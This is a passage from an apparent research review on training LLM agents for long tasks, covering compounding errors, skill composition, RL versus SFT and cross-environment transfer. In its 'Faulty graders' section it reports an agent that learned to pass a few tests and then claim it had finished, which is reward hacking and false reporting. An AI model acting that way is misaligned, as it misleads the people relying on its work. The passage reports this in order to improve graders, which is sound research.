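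Better accuracy per move could produce this result without any special skill at long tasks. Suppose training on short puzzles raises accuracy on each cell from 95 to 99 per cent. Under the p^h formula, success on 45-cell puzzles would rise from 10 to 64 per cent, even if the model had never practised on one. According to WisPaper, the models coped with longer puzzles but struggled with ones that needed an unfamiliar solving technique. This limit also fits the explanation.

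Sudoku is a favourable case, however. After 15 correct moves, a puzzle with 45 empty cells has become one with 30, so only the opening moves fall outside the model's training. The grid always has 81 squares and shows everything the player needs to know. Most office work starts out familiar but becomes less so as files, drafts and intermediate results accumulate. By the later steps, the agent faces a situation unlike any in a short task.

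### Workflows in which results accumulate

In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) built workflows of this second kind. Each is a chain of 4, 8 or 16 table operations, such as sorting rows or selecting columns, and each operation produces a new table for the next one to use. At every turn, the prompt shows all the tables so far, so the agent doesn't have to remember anything. The prompt also shows two candidate operations, one of which is the correct next step. The agent picks one and writes the tool call, and software does the calculation. A wrong call returns an error and changes nothing. The agent can make up to twice as many calls as the workflow needs.

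For SFT, the smaller models imitated 800 correct actions, taken from 200 four-step, 100 eight-step or 50 sixteen-step workflows. The table shows how many of 20 test workflows each model completed. The full view shows the agent the contents of every table. The compact view shows only the contents of the tables needed for the correct next step, along with the names of the others.

| Model and training | View | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
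|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, untrained | Full | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.7B, four-step workflows | Full | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| 1.7B, four-step workflows | Compact | – | 20 | 18 |
| 1.7B, workflows of the tested length | Full | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| 8B, untrained | Full | – | 1 | 0 |
| 8B, untrained | Compact | – | 15 | 16 |
| 27B, untrained | Full | – | 19 | 16 |
| 27B, untrained | Compact | – | 20 | 20 |

A 1.7-billion-parameter model can complete sixteen-step workflows, since training at that length gave 17 completions out of 20. But skill at four steps did not carry over to sixteen, and compounding errors cannot explain why. The model succeeded in all 20 attempts at four steps, so its true success rate there is unlikely to be below about 86 per cent. Even that rate would give 55 per cent at sixteen steps if reliability per step stayed constant.

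Nie and colleagues also placed the model in correct intermediate states and asked only for the next action, so that no earlier mistake could affect it. After the fourth step, it chose correctly 68.8 per cent of the time in eight-step workflows and 50.4 per cent in sixteen-step ones. Guessing between the two candidates would give 50 per cent. Yet an agent that guessed at random on every call would finish more than half of the sixteen-step workflows, because it is allowed 32 calls and wrong ones do no harm. The trained model finished none, so it presumably got stuck repeating the same wrong calls.

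In the compact view, the same model completed 18 of 20 sixteen-step workflows. The model had help in this test, because the software that hid the tables knew the correct next action. When the wrong candidate action used a table whose contents were hidden, the model could rule it out for that reason alone. An agent at work has no such help, so the result shows what the model could do once something else had found the relevant table.

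Nie and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the hint from the effect of hiding the other tables. With all tables visible and a hint naming the one needed for the next step, the four-step model completed 7 of 20 sixteen-step workflows. With the same hint in the compact view, it completed 19. The hint therefore accounts for part of the improvement, but what the agent sees also matters. Showing only the two newest tables, a view chosen without knowledge of the answer, led to no completed workflows in that comparison and 4 of 20 in another.

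The amount of text is not a sufficient explanation either. In a test on eight-step workflows, Nie and colleagues added eight irrelevant tables, which lengthened the average prompt from 542 to 2,390 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The number of completed workflows fell from 8 to 7 out of 20. Smaller additions resulted in 4 to 8 completions, with no consistent trend. Older tables from the workflow may be harder to ignore than unrelated ones, but the experiments don't separate the effect of their contents from that of their position or prominence.

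Another experiment produced the same kind of failure without changing the workflow length. Nie and colleagues trained models on sixteen-step workflows in one view and tested them on workflows of the same length in both views. In each of three training runs, the 1.7B model trained in the compact view completed 50 of 50 workflows in that view and none in the full view. An 8B model trained in the compact view completed 49 in that view and none in the full view. The 8B model trained in the full view completed all 50 in both. If someone had trained the compact-view models on short tasks and tested them on long ones in the full view, the result would have looked like an inability to handle long tasks.

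Training in the full view, with everything visible, did not always work. In one variant, the right operation depended on whether the current table contained a negative number. Models trained in the full view were close to chance at choosing the operation, while models trained in the compact view always chose correctly in that view.

Larger models had less trouble with the accumulated tables. The untrained 27B model completed 16 of 20 sixteen-step workflows in the full view, although it made a wrong call in every one. It averaged 22.8 calls for 16 operations, so it succeeded by reading the error and trying again. The workflows make that easy by rejecting wrong calls before they do any damage, whereas an agent that puts the wrong figure in a report usually receives no error message.

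Nie and colleagues looked for the same pattern in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. They trained the 27B model on tasks that take at most 24 actions. It completed 26 of 30 runs on new tasks in that range, but only 5 of 30 on tasks of 41 to 100 actions. The long tasks also involve different kinds of experiment, so length may not be the only reason for the drop. Adding longer examples to the training raised the share of individual actions that matched the reference solution from 70 to 82 per cent, but the model completed only 27 of 90 runs, compared with 46 for the model trained only on short tasks.

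### Chains of problems in a single answer

*R-HORIZON* (2025) tests models that reason at length before answering. Its tests include programming and web search, but the mathematics part involves no tools or tables. That part links problems with whole-number answers into chains. If the first answer is 12 and the second problem contains the number 30, *R-HORIZON* replaces the 30 with "the previous answer plus 18". A model that solved the first problem needs only one easy addition to recover the original second problem. It scores only if it answers every problem in the chain correctly.

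Chaining problems together lowered scores much more on some sets of problems than on others. DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3 per cent of single problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and 24.6 per cent of chains of five. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved about 51 per cent of the chains. Qwen3-235B-Thinking fell from 92.3 to 29.2 per cent on the same examination, where independent errors would have given about 67 per cent. On the 2024 examination, it solved 93.7 per cent of single problems and 69.2 per cent of chains of five, close to the 72 per cent expected if errors were independent. *R-HORIZON* attributes such differences to harder problems, although Qwen3-235B-Thinking's scores on single problems from the two years were nearly equal.

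Most errors were mistakes within a problem, which multiplied as the chain grew, and few came from carrying a number from one problem to the next. Models often spent too much of their reasoning on some problems, or stopped after answering only a few. When they checked their work, they usually checked the current problem and missed mistakes in earlier ones.

*R-HORIZON* also used the chains for RL, starting from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and rewarding only the last answer. The table gives results on MATH500, a standard set of competition problems. The last column is the single-problem score raised to the eighth power, which is roughly the score to expect if errors were independent.

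| RL training on | Single problems (%) | Chains of eight (%) | Expected for eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 93.6 | 11.8 | 59 |
| Single problems | 95.6 | 8.4 | 70 |
| Chains of two | 95.4 | 21.4 | 69 |
| Chains of four | 94.6 | 50.6 | 64 |
| Chains of one to four, mixed | 96.8 | 47.8 | 77 |

Training on single problems made the model slightly better at them and slightly worse at chains of eight. After training on chains of four, it solved half of the chains of eight, which were twice as long as any it had trained on. So training on moderately long tasks can teach a model to handle longer ones, but this model had to train on some chains first. Training on the mixture of lengths worked almost as well, unlike the random mixture in Motwani and colleagues' experiment. *R-HORIZON* left out chains that the model had little chance of solving, which may be why it kept earning rewards.

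Training on longer tasks also helped the model with short ones. It scored 65.4 per cent on single problems from the 2024 AIME after training on pairs of problems, compared with 57.9 per cent after training on single problems.

### How much of a long run should a model imitate?

In SFT, a developer can also shorten the training examples by cutting off the end of each recorded run. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) used about 59,400 recorded runs of DeepSeek-V3.2 working at a command line. They trained versions of Qwen3-8B to imitate roughly the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each run, then tested each version eight times on every task in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks.

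| | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved at least six times in eight | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Hours of training | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

The model trained on examples cut to 4,000 tokens tended to give up early. In a web-scraping task, it noticed the faulty output but treated it as acceptable, or edited the final report without fixing the corrupted data file behind it. This may be because Dang and colleagues' cuts removed the endings of all longer runs, leaving many examples of stopping within 4,000 tokens. The cuts also left little of what the teacher does after a first attempt fails.

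Training on more of each run helped most on tasks where some failure is unavoidable. In one task, the agent modernises an old Fortran program, and the build has to fail before the agent can find out what to repair. The model trained with the shortest cutoff succeeded in 2 of 8 attempts, and the model trained with the longest succeeded in 7 of 8. On a password-cracking task, the two models trained with shorter cutoffs never succeeded, while those trained with longer cutoffs succeeded in 4 and 5 of 8 attempts, typically after about 30 turns.

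The agent trained with a 16,000-token cutoff sometimes kept working when it should have stopped. On the web-scraping task, it often wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting problem, and then either corrected it repeatedly or broke the script trying to fix it. It completed a text-editing task in 3 of 8 runs, averaging 23 turns per run, while the version trained with an 8,000-token cutoff completed it in 5, averaging 13. From the second-longest cutoff to the longest, the agent gained 18 successes on some tasks and lost 19 on others, so its total hardly changed.

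Dang and colleagues say the levelling off occurs because the later parts of runs vary more than the openings, so a model learns less about them from the same number of examples. They acknowledge that this does not explain the excessive persistence. The exact best cutoff is also uncertain, because the margins they report, of two or three successes, come from repeated tests of the same trained models and so leave out variation between training runs. That variation can be large. Among Nie and colleagues' three 1.7B models trained and tested in the full view, completions ranged from 35 to 49 out of 50.

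Training in two stages worked better than imitating 16,000 tokens from the start. Dang and colleagues first trained on 8,000 tokens, then continued with the 75 per cent of long runs whose later parts the model already predicted best. Successful attempts rose from 110 to 126, compared with 123 when the second stage used every eligible run. Most of the gain at this length therefore seems to come from the order of training or from the additional training, not from the selection, although the paper presents the result as evidence that selecting the right runs matters more than using all of them.

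### What changes when a task gets longer

Training carried over to longer puzzles in Kim and colleagues' experiments but not to longer table workflows in Nie and colleagues'. Model size cannot explain the difference, since both used Qwen3-1.7B. The increase in task length between training and test explains some of it. The puzzles grew by half, from 30 empty cells to 45, and macro actions let the agent solve them in fewer turns. The table workflows were two and four times as long as those in training, and the agent had to take every step separately.

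RL and SFT also have different difficulties. SFT supplies a correct action at every step, so a model can learn from sixteen-step examples without having to discover a sixteen-step solution. The instability that Kim and colleagues found is specific to learning from rewards. This does not mean that RL always transfers better, because the model in *R-HORIZON* was trained with RL on single problems and still failed at chains of them.

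Some evidence suggests that imitation learning handles a change in distance to the goal worse than RL does. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) trains systems simpler than language models to reach a given goal. As the training goals moved further away, systems trained by imitation became worse at reaching nearby goals. Systems trained by RL declined less, by an amount that depended on the RL method. Distance alone did not predict the size of the decline. The proposed explanation is that a distant goal gives less information about which action to take now.

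The experiments also measure length in different units: empty cells, table operations, linked problems or tokens of a recorded run. Wang and colleagues argue that no single count of steps defines a long task. They point to Vending-Bench, a test whose runs exceed 20 million tokens although each decision is simple.

Length by itself makes it harder to learn from a final reward. It also gives a trained agent more chances to fail, so its success rate falls roughly as p^h. A fall from 20 completions to none is much steeper than that and needs another cause. In the table workflows, the likely cause is the growing set of earlier results. In the chains of problems, it may be the growing amount of reasoning, and at the command line it is partly the lack of examples of recovering from errors late in a task. An agent trained to reconcile three files might therefore manage thirty if it closes each one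 when it finishes, so that its screen always looks similar. If it keeps all thirty open in one workbook, by the twentieth file it faces a situation that never came up in training. A larger model might cope anyway, but Nie and colleagues tested their trained 8B and 27B models on table workflows only at the lengths used in training.

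## Can a model combine skills it learned separately?

An agent that produces a quarterly report has to repeat the same operation many times and also switch between collecting data, reconciling it, building the report and sending it. In most controlled experiments, models that practised only the separate skills usually failed at combinations of them, so a task bank that covers each stage separately may not be enough. Practice on small combinations often helped with larger ones.

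### Functions inside functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that alter a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated adjacent letters, and another appends a reversed copy of the string. Applying them in that order changes "tihess" to "tihes" and then to "tihessehit". An atomic skill is the ability to predict what one function does to a string. A compositional skill is the ability to predict the output when functions are nested, as in f(g(x)).

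Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, all 25 functions separately. The model solved problems with the code in view, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on its correct solutions with the code deleted, so that it had to memorise what each function did. The code stayed hidden in the second stage. Copies of the model practised either single functions or pairs using RL, with a reward only for the correct final string. Another copy practised pairs by imitating its own correct solutions, a form of SFT called rejection fine-tuning. The tests combined functions that had never appeared in a combination during training. The table gives approximate accuracy in per cent.

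| Second stage | One function | Two | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | 90 | under 25 | near 0 | near 0 |
| RL on pairs | – | 64 | 27 | 15 |
| Imitation on pairs | – | 15 | under 3 | – |

If errors were independent, a model that got about 90 per cent of single functions right would get 81 per cent of pairs right. The model trained with RL on single functions scored far below that. RL on pairs taught an ability that extended to three and four functions, though accuracy fell quickly as more functions were nested. Part of that drop may come from input length, because several functions make a string longer and the outer functions in a deep nest often receive more than the 3 to 10 letters the model learned on.

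Yuan and colleagues had another language model classify the answers to three-function problems. Without RL on pairs of functions, the model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers and worked out only one function. After RL on pairs, this error disappeared, and most remaining failures were mistakes about what a single function does.

That is a large change in behaviour, but the model may not have learned a wholly new skill. An ordinary Llama model has already been trained on a lot of nested code. The first stage then trained it on about 116,000 examples that each contained exactly one function, which could have biased it towards handling only one. RL on pairs may have partly reversed that bias. Training an agent on a bank of tasks that all end after a single stage could create the same kind of bias.

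The ability to combine skills also transferred to another task. In Countdown, a model has to make a target number from given numbers using basic arithmetic, such as 99 from 95, 14 and 18. A model that had learned the elements of both tasks solved about 17 per cent of three-number problems. It solved about 20 per cent after RL on single string functions, and 35 per cent after RL on a mixture of single functions and pairs. Neither round of RL included Countdown. A model that had the same string training but had never learned the elements of Countdown failed completely.

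### Which combinations does a model need to see?

Other experiments give conflicting results on whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has only learned separately. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to solve chains of three to five algebra problems, using each result in the next. RL helped considerably if the preceding SFT had included some two-problem chains, but brought no improvement otherwise, even though the model could solve each kind of problem separately. *Select and Improve* notes the conflict with Yuan and colleagues' result. The starting length probably explains much of it. Yuan and colleagues' model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, so RL had successes to reinforce. A model that starts on chains of three to five may have no successes, in which case every advantage is zero.

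Whether and how a model learns the individual skills also matters. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, used invented biographies to separate recalling a memorised fact from using a fact in the prompt. A model learned to combine the two through RL only if it had first learned each one through SFT. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) removed a third of the atomic skills from RL training and then tested ways of putting them back. Including them in combinations restored much of the lost performance, but teaching them as isolated exercises did little for deeper combinations.

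*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) also varied how skills were combined, using operations on data structures, such as inserting an item into a list. One group of models practised single operations and another practised whole sequences, for the same number of training steps. Practising single operations gave small gains on tasks that repeated one operation, and little or none on tasks that alternated insertions and deletions. Practising sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations.

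The gap was widest on tasks that split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. The model trained on single operations fell to almost zero on larger merging tasks, and even the model trained on whole tasks got much worse as the merging tasks grew. All the models were nearly perfect on the single operations, so more practice on those could hardly have helped. The quarterly report is a task of this kind, since the agent reconciles each region's figures separately and then combines them.

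He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound:

probability of failing the whole task ≤ C · ε

Here ε is the error rate on single operations in training, and C measures how poorly that training covers the situations that arise in a correct run of the whole task. For each situation, one adds up its frequency at each of the T steps and divides the total by its share of the training data. C is the largest of these ratios. With perfect coverage C equals T, so a 1 per cent error rate guarantees a failure rate of at most 10 per cent over ten steps. Suppose instead that one situation makes up 5 per cent of cases at every step but only 0.5 per cent of the training data. C is then at least 100, which puts the bound on the failure rate at 100 per cent or more, so it guarantees nothing. If the situation never occurs in training, the bound doesn't apply, and a model can score perfectly on every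 part and still fail the whole task. Merging tasks create such situations because several operations can be ready at once, which never happens in a single-operation exercise.

Conversely, if a mistake in a task's first operation ruins the result, a model that usually completes whole tasks must usually get that operation right.

A pilot test with function calls produced the same asymmetry, but the calls ran in parallel, so it tested whether a model could issue several calls, not whether it could carry a result from one to the next. *OMEGA* (2025) offers a closer comparison from mathematics. RL often brought models above 69 per cent on each of two skills, but almost all of them still failed on problems that needed both.

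The number of steps also doesn't reliably predict which combinations a model will manage. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, followed models as they learned the arithmetic puzzle Countdown and represented each solution as a tree. Models mastered balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and their performance on right-heavy trees remained fragile even when the depth was the same.

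### How much long experience is enough?

Developers don't know exactly what data most models were trained on, so they can't tell whether a model has already seen long procedures. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch in an invented world of recipes. The agent starts with a few materials and has to make a target item, often by making several intermediate items first. Short tasks need 1 to 5 steps, middle tasks 6 to 8, and long tasks 9 or more.

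A model trained only on short tasks solved 93.12 per cent of new short tasks in at least one of eight attempts, but only 0.83 per cent of middle-length tasks and no long ones. Its training included chains of up to five steps, so it had seen recipes combined, but it could almost never build chains longer than those it had seen. Adding 5 per cent of the middle-length runs to its training raised its success rate on middle-length tasks to 51.88 per cent by the same measure.

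Those few runs did little for long tasks, where pass@8 stayed at about 1 per cent. Training on 5 per cent of the long runs raised it to 11.46 per cent, and training on half of them raised it to 78.54 per cent. A little experience with longer tasks therefore helped a lot in going from five steps to eight, but much less well beyond that. A frontier model has been trained on many long procedures and presumably starts from a better position.

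RL did not always make up for poor initial training. Men and colleagues also trained models on data in which bad planning patterns outnumbered good ones by two to one. Average success across the three lengths was 15.2 per cent after this training. RL on short tasks, with a reward only for the final result, raised it to 22.6 per cent, while RL on long tasks lowered it to 13.6 per cent. On the same long tasks, on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model gives feedback on every word of the student's own attempts, raised average success to 33.8 per cent. This method requires a teacher that can already do the tasks.

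### Skills within a turn, behaviours across turns

Recipes and string functions are very different from office work. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that work at a command line and proposes using different stages of training for different purposes. It defines a skill as the ability to carry out one turn correctly, such as writing a search command or installing a package. A behaviour is a pattern in how the agent chooses its actions across turns, such as exploring the files before changing anything, verifying a result before declaring the job done, or dropping an approach that keeps failing.

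They hypothesize that pre-training and SFT supply the skills, while RL mainly shapes the behaviours that combine them. They call this agentic compositional generalization. If so, task banks look more useful than the string experiment suggests, because an agent could learn from short, separate tasks to verify its work and keep doing so in a long workflow.

Yao and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, which they trained first with SFT and then with RL. They used a language model to identify which of 60 skills the agent used in its runs on 589 tasks. Skills that were rare before RL remained rare afterwards. Skills that had tended to occur together still did, with a correlation of 0.83 between the patterns before and after RL. The pattern of which tasks drew on similar skills changed more, with a correlation of only 0.27. They interpret this as a sign that RL reorganised how the agent used the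 skills it had. But the two correlations are hard to compare, because the first uses similarities measured over 589 tasks and the second uses similarities measured over only 60 skills. The second is therefore noisier and would probably be lower even between two sets of runs by an unchanged agent.

Yao and colleagues then asked what distinguishes successful runs from failed ones. They compared two statistical predictors of success. One used the skills that appeared in a run and the type of task, and the other used 12 behaviours, such as repeating a command or verifying before stopping. They measured each predictor by its AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen solved run higher than a randomly chosen unsolved one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. After RL, the predictor based on behaviours reached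 0.74, up from 0.64 before RL. The predictor based on skills and task type stayed near 0.55.

This doesn't show that behaviour matters more than skill. The skill features record only whether a skill appeared in a run, not whether the agent used it well, so a faulty search command counts the same as a correct one. The correlation also doesn't show that the behaviours cause success. A hard task can make an agent both repeat itself and fail, and solving a task gives an agent a result worth verifying.

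Yao and colleagues tested two of the behaviours by training on them directly. Verifying before finishing was one of the two best predictors of success, but rewarding it did not help, at least in the form they rewarded. The agent verified more often but solved no more tasks. A small penalty for repetitive turns reduced repetition and improved the results.

Two other experiments fit the hypothesis better. In the first, two models were each trained on 13,600 SFT runs, one set covering a narrow range of skills and the other a wide range, and they scored similarly before RL. After the same RL, the model trained on the wider range scored clearly higher. In the second, RL covered only debugging and system administration, but success on data-processing tasks still rose from 29.2 to 47.7 per cent. The agent presumably learned something that was not specific to debugging, although all the tasks came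 from one synthetic collection and used the same harness.

### Faulty graders

If RL shapes behaviour through its rewards, training with a flawed grader will produce bad behaviour. In one of Yao and colleagues' early runs, an agent received partial reward for passing some of a task's tests. After SFT on the narrow range of skills, it learned to pass a few tests and then say it had finished. Its scores rose on tasks like those in training but fell on outside benchmarks. After SFT on the wide range, the same rewards improved scores on the outside benchmarks.

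They therefore audited TMax, a public set of about 15,000 synthetic command-line environments. More than 60 per cent had at least one flaw, such as a weak grader or a grader that did not match the instructions. Their training recipe, RIVER, drops these environments and the tasks that GPT-5.4 failed on both attempts. This left about 3,500 environments, fewer than 30 per cent of the original set. RIVER can also add the penalty for repetition.

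Across models from 2 to 27 billion parameters, training on the smaller set improved benchmark scores over the untrained model by more than training on the full set did. The improvement was on average 106 per cent larger on Terminal-Bench-Lite and 30 per cent larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Better graders may not explain all of the difference, because the filter removed very hard tasks along with faulty graders, and the figures for the full set came from TMax's own report. Still, a developer who adds more environments of the same quality as the full set could be adding a lot of misleading reward.

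### Does RL add abilities or bring them out?

Yao and colleagues' account, in which RL rearranges skills that a model already has, is related to a wider dispute. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after RL, varying the number of attempts. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and sometimes overtook them when given many. On this view, RL makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, and can make it lose some of the rarer ones. That is plausible, because standard RL has nothing to reinforce when every attempt at a problem fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that these are the problems at the edge of a model's ability.

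Yuan and colleagues reply that Yue and colleagues tested RL on problems the original models could already solve within many attempts, which left RL little room to improve them. In Yuan and colleagues' own results, the gap between the models before and after RL shrinks with more attempts on problems with one or two functions, but on five nested functions it widens from 4 percentage points with a single attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found something similar with a model whose entire pre-training they controlled, which rules out earlier practice they didn't know about. The model first learned simple rules for rewriting symbols, and RL then enabled it to solve problems that the original model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

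The evidence for agents is more mixed. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter search agent 64 attempts at each question. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. The original agent solved 77 of 100 such questions at least once, and the RL-trained agent solved 81, including five that the original never solved and all but one of those it did. This difference could easily be chance, though the paper calls it an expansion of what the agent can do. On mathematics problems, which the training did not include, the RL-trained agent solved three that the original didn't and failed three that the original solved. There is stronger evidence that RL did better than SFT on the same 200 training problems. The RL-trained agent solved nine of the sequential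 questions that the SFT agent never did, and the SFT agent solved only one that the RL-trained agent didn't.

Men and colleagues doubt that pass@k can show whether RL has taught a model a new ability on long tasks. Suppose a model chooses the right action 60 per cent of the time at each of 15 steps. It completes the whole task about once in 2,100 attempts, so its pass@8 is close to zero even though it gets most steps right. If RL then makes it succeed, Men and colleagues do not count that as a new ability, because pre-training may already have given the model what it needed. The same objection applies to Yuan and colleagues' five-function problems. But an office has no use for an agent that succeeds once in 2,100 attempts, so for workflows the distinction between gaining a new ability and using an existing one far more reliably matters less than the dispute suggests.

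The improvement from reinforcement learning (RL) may lie mostly in how agents act after a mistake. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found that RL-trained agents kept their lead over the original models as the number of attempts grew. They then placed a 4-billion-parameter model, before and after RL, in identical situations and compared its next actions. The RL-trained version chose better in only 46.8 per cent of situations in a coding task and 42.8 per cent in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes. When the researchers inserted a wrong action just beforehand, it chose better in 67.3 and 65.7 per cent. Starting from those errors, it finished 38.5 per cent of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9 per cent for the original, and 51.3 per cent of the games, compared with 38.6 per cent.

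In the earlier formula for recovery, RL seems to have raised r, the share of mistakes an agent repairs, but not p, its accuracy at each step. The scoring may understate p somewhat, because Zhu and colleagues valued each FrozenLake move as if every later move would be perfect, and an agent that makes mistakes may do better with a safer move. But on the coding task, too, the reward for whole runs rose during training while the average score for single steps fell. These results support Yao and colleagues' emphasis on behaviour across turns, and they come from intervening on the runs instead of correlating features with success.

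An agent that relies on recovering from mistakes needs enough turns to correct them and actions that can be corrected. When Zhu and colleagues allowed fewer turns, the advantage of RL shrank, and on some tasks it reversed. Varying the number of turns during training reduced the problem. In a workflow with many spare turns, such an agent may do well when reconciling figures, but not when sending the finished report to a client, because it can't take the report back.

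## Does training in one environment help in another?

Two offices that produce the same kind of quarterly report may use accounting software with different tools and rules. A task bank can imitate only some of that software, so its value depends partly on whether skills learned in one environment carry over to others. In small controlled experiments, they carried over weakly, and training sometimes made a model worse in other environments. The most encouraging result comes from a larger model that got better at programming after training on office work, but its office tasks were already long.

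### Five environments, each used for training and testing

Xi and colleagues, whose web-shop experiment gave an early example of weak transfer, used RL to train copies of two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained each copy in one of five text environments and tested it in all five. In WebShop the agent shops in a simulated store, in SearchQA it answers questions with a search engine, in TextCraft it makes items from Minecraft recipes, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it moves around a grid. The table shows the change in the 7B model's score, in points, with the training environment in bold.

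| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | **+57.9** | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | **+14.9** | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | **+47.3** | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | **+65.4** | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | **+21.8** |

The average gain was 41.5 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others. The 3B model showed the same contrast. Training it in WebShop raised its score there by 72.6 points and its scores elsewhere by an average of 6.3. Across all five training environments, its average gain elsewhere was 3.3 points. Counting both models, training lowered the score in 12 of the 40 pairings of a training environment with a different test environment.

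Even the 7B model's small average gain depends heavily on BabyAI, where training in any other environment helped. Without BabyAI as a test environment, the average gain falls to about 1.7 points. Xi and colleagues suggest that BabyAI and TextCraft are easy to transfer to because they need little background knowledge. ALFWorld is harder to transfer to, partly because it returns "Nothing happens" for every invalid action, without indicating what went wrong.

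BabyAI also shows the agent a list of valid actions at every turn. Xi and colleagues blame this list for the worst result in the table, the fall from 28.6 to 10.3 in WebShop, because an agent that learns to rely on the list performs poorly without it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B model trained with the same list and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4.

The largest gain outside the training environment, from SearchQA to WebShop, is easier to explain. In WebShop, the untrained agent tended to paste the customer's whole request into the search box. After training in SearchQA, it searched for the key details and picked them out of the results. An agent trained in ALFWorld had not learned to do this, and when Xi and colleagues put it in SearchQA, it repeated almost the same search until it failed. The gain in WebShop seems to have come more from a particular skill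 that it shares with SearchQA than from general competence as an agent.

The ability to keep track of the state and of earlier information, which long workflows need, transferred poorly. Xi and colleagues had a language model classify the agents' failures. In WebShop, losing track of these things caused 4.3 per cent of failures for agents trained there and 21.9 per cent for agents trained elsewhere.

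### Harder tasks and additional environments

Transfer from easy to hard tasks within one environment worked much better. Xi and colleagues divided the tasks by how often the untrained 7B model solved them, not by length. After training only on easy WebShop tasks, the model's score on hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5, close to the 81.4 it reached after training on hard ones. Training runs had a limit of between 5 and 30 turns, depending on the environment, so the experiment did not test whole workflows.

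Xi and colleagues recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones. Their results support this less strongly than their summary suggests, because that order gave the best overall score in only five of the ten combinations of model and environment.

They also trained the 7B model in one environment after another, covering all 20 ordered pairs. A model trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, compared with 80.9 for a model trained only there, and its WebShop score barely changed, from 86.5 to 86.3. So a developer can add an environment without the model forgetting the previous one, but the earlier training gave it only a small advantage in the new one. Training in all five environments in sequence worked about as well as mixing their tasks together. Both are reasonable ways to cover five known environments, but because the training included all five, none was left for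 testing whether the model improved in an unfamiliar one.

Each two-stage experiment tested the model in three environments it had not trained in. Adding a second training environment sometimes lowered scores in these. The model trained in TextCraft scored 38.3 in WebShop, but only 23.0 after further training in BabyAI. The order of training also affected scores. Training in BabyAI and then SearchQA gave a TextCraft score 15.6 points higher than the reverse order. Xi and colleagues think this is because BabyAI gives plenty of feedback and SearchQA very little, so the better order moves from easy to hard.

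### Which environments do the least damage?

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied which features of a training environment help an agent perform well in other environments. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RL in WebShop, ALFWorld, ScienceWorld (the simulated school laboratory) or Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target without getting it stuck. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

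The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or ScienceWorld, so Liu and colleagues first trained two starting versions. They gave one a short period of RL in WebShop, and the other SFT on expert demonstrations from ScienceWorld and on the model's own runs in WebShop and ALFWorld. From these starting points, RL in one environment lowered the score in another in 16 of 18 combinations. In 11 of the 18, the model had already trained in the test environment, so some of the decline is forgetting. Xi and colleagues started from models without such training, which may be why they more often found small gains. When Liu and colleagues write that an environment generalises well, they mostly mean that training there lowers scores in other environments by less.

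By that standard, ScienceWorld was the best training environment for models that started with SFT, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. ALFWorld's household chores are more lifelike than Sokoban's box puzzles, so realism doesn't explain the order. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld both involve handling objects in rooms, yet RL in ALFWorld lowered the ScienceWorld score from 18.0 to 10.0 per cent, while RL in Sokoban lowered it only to 13.0.

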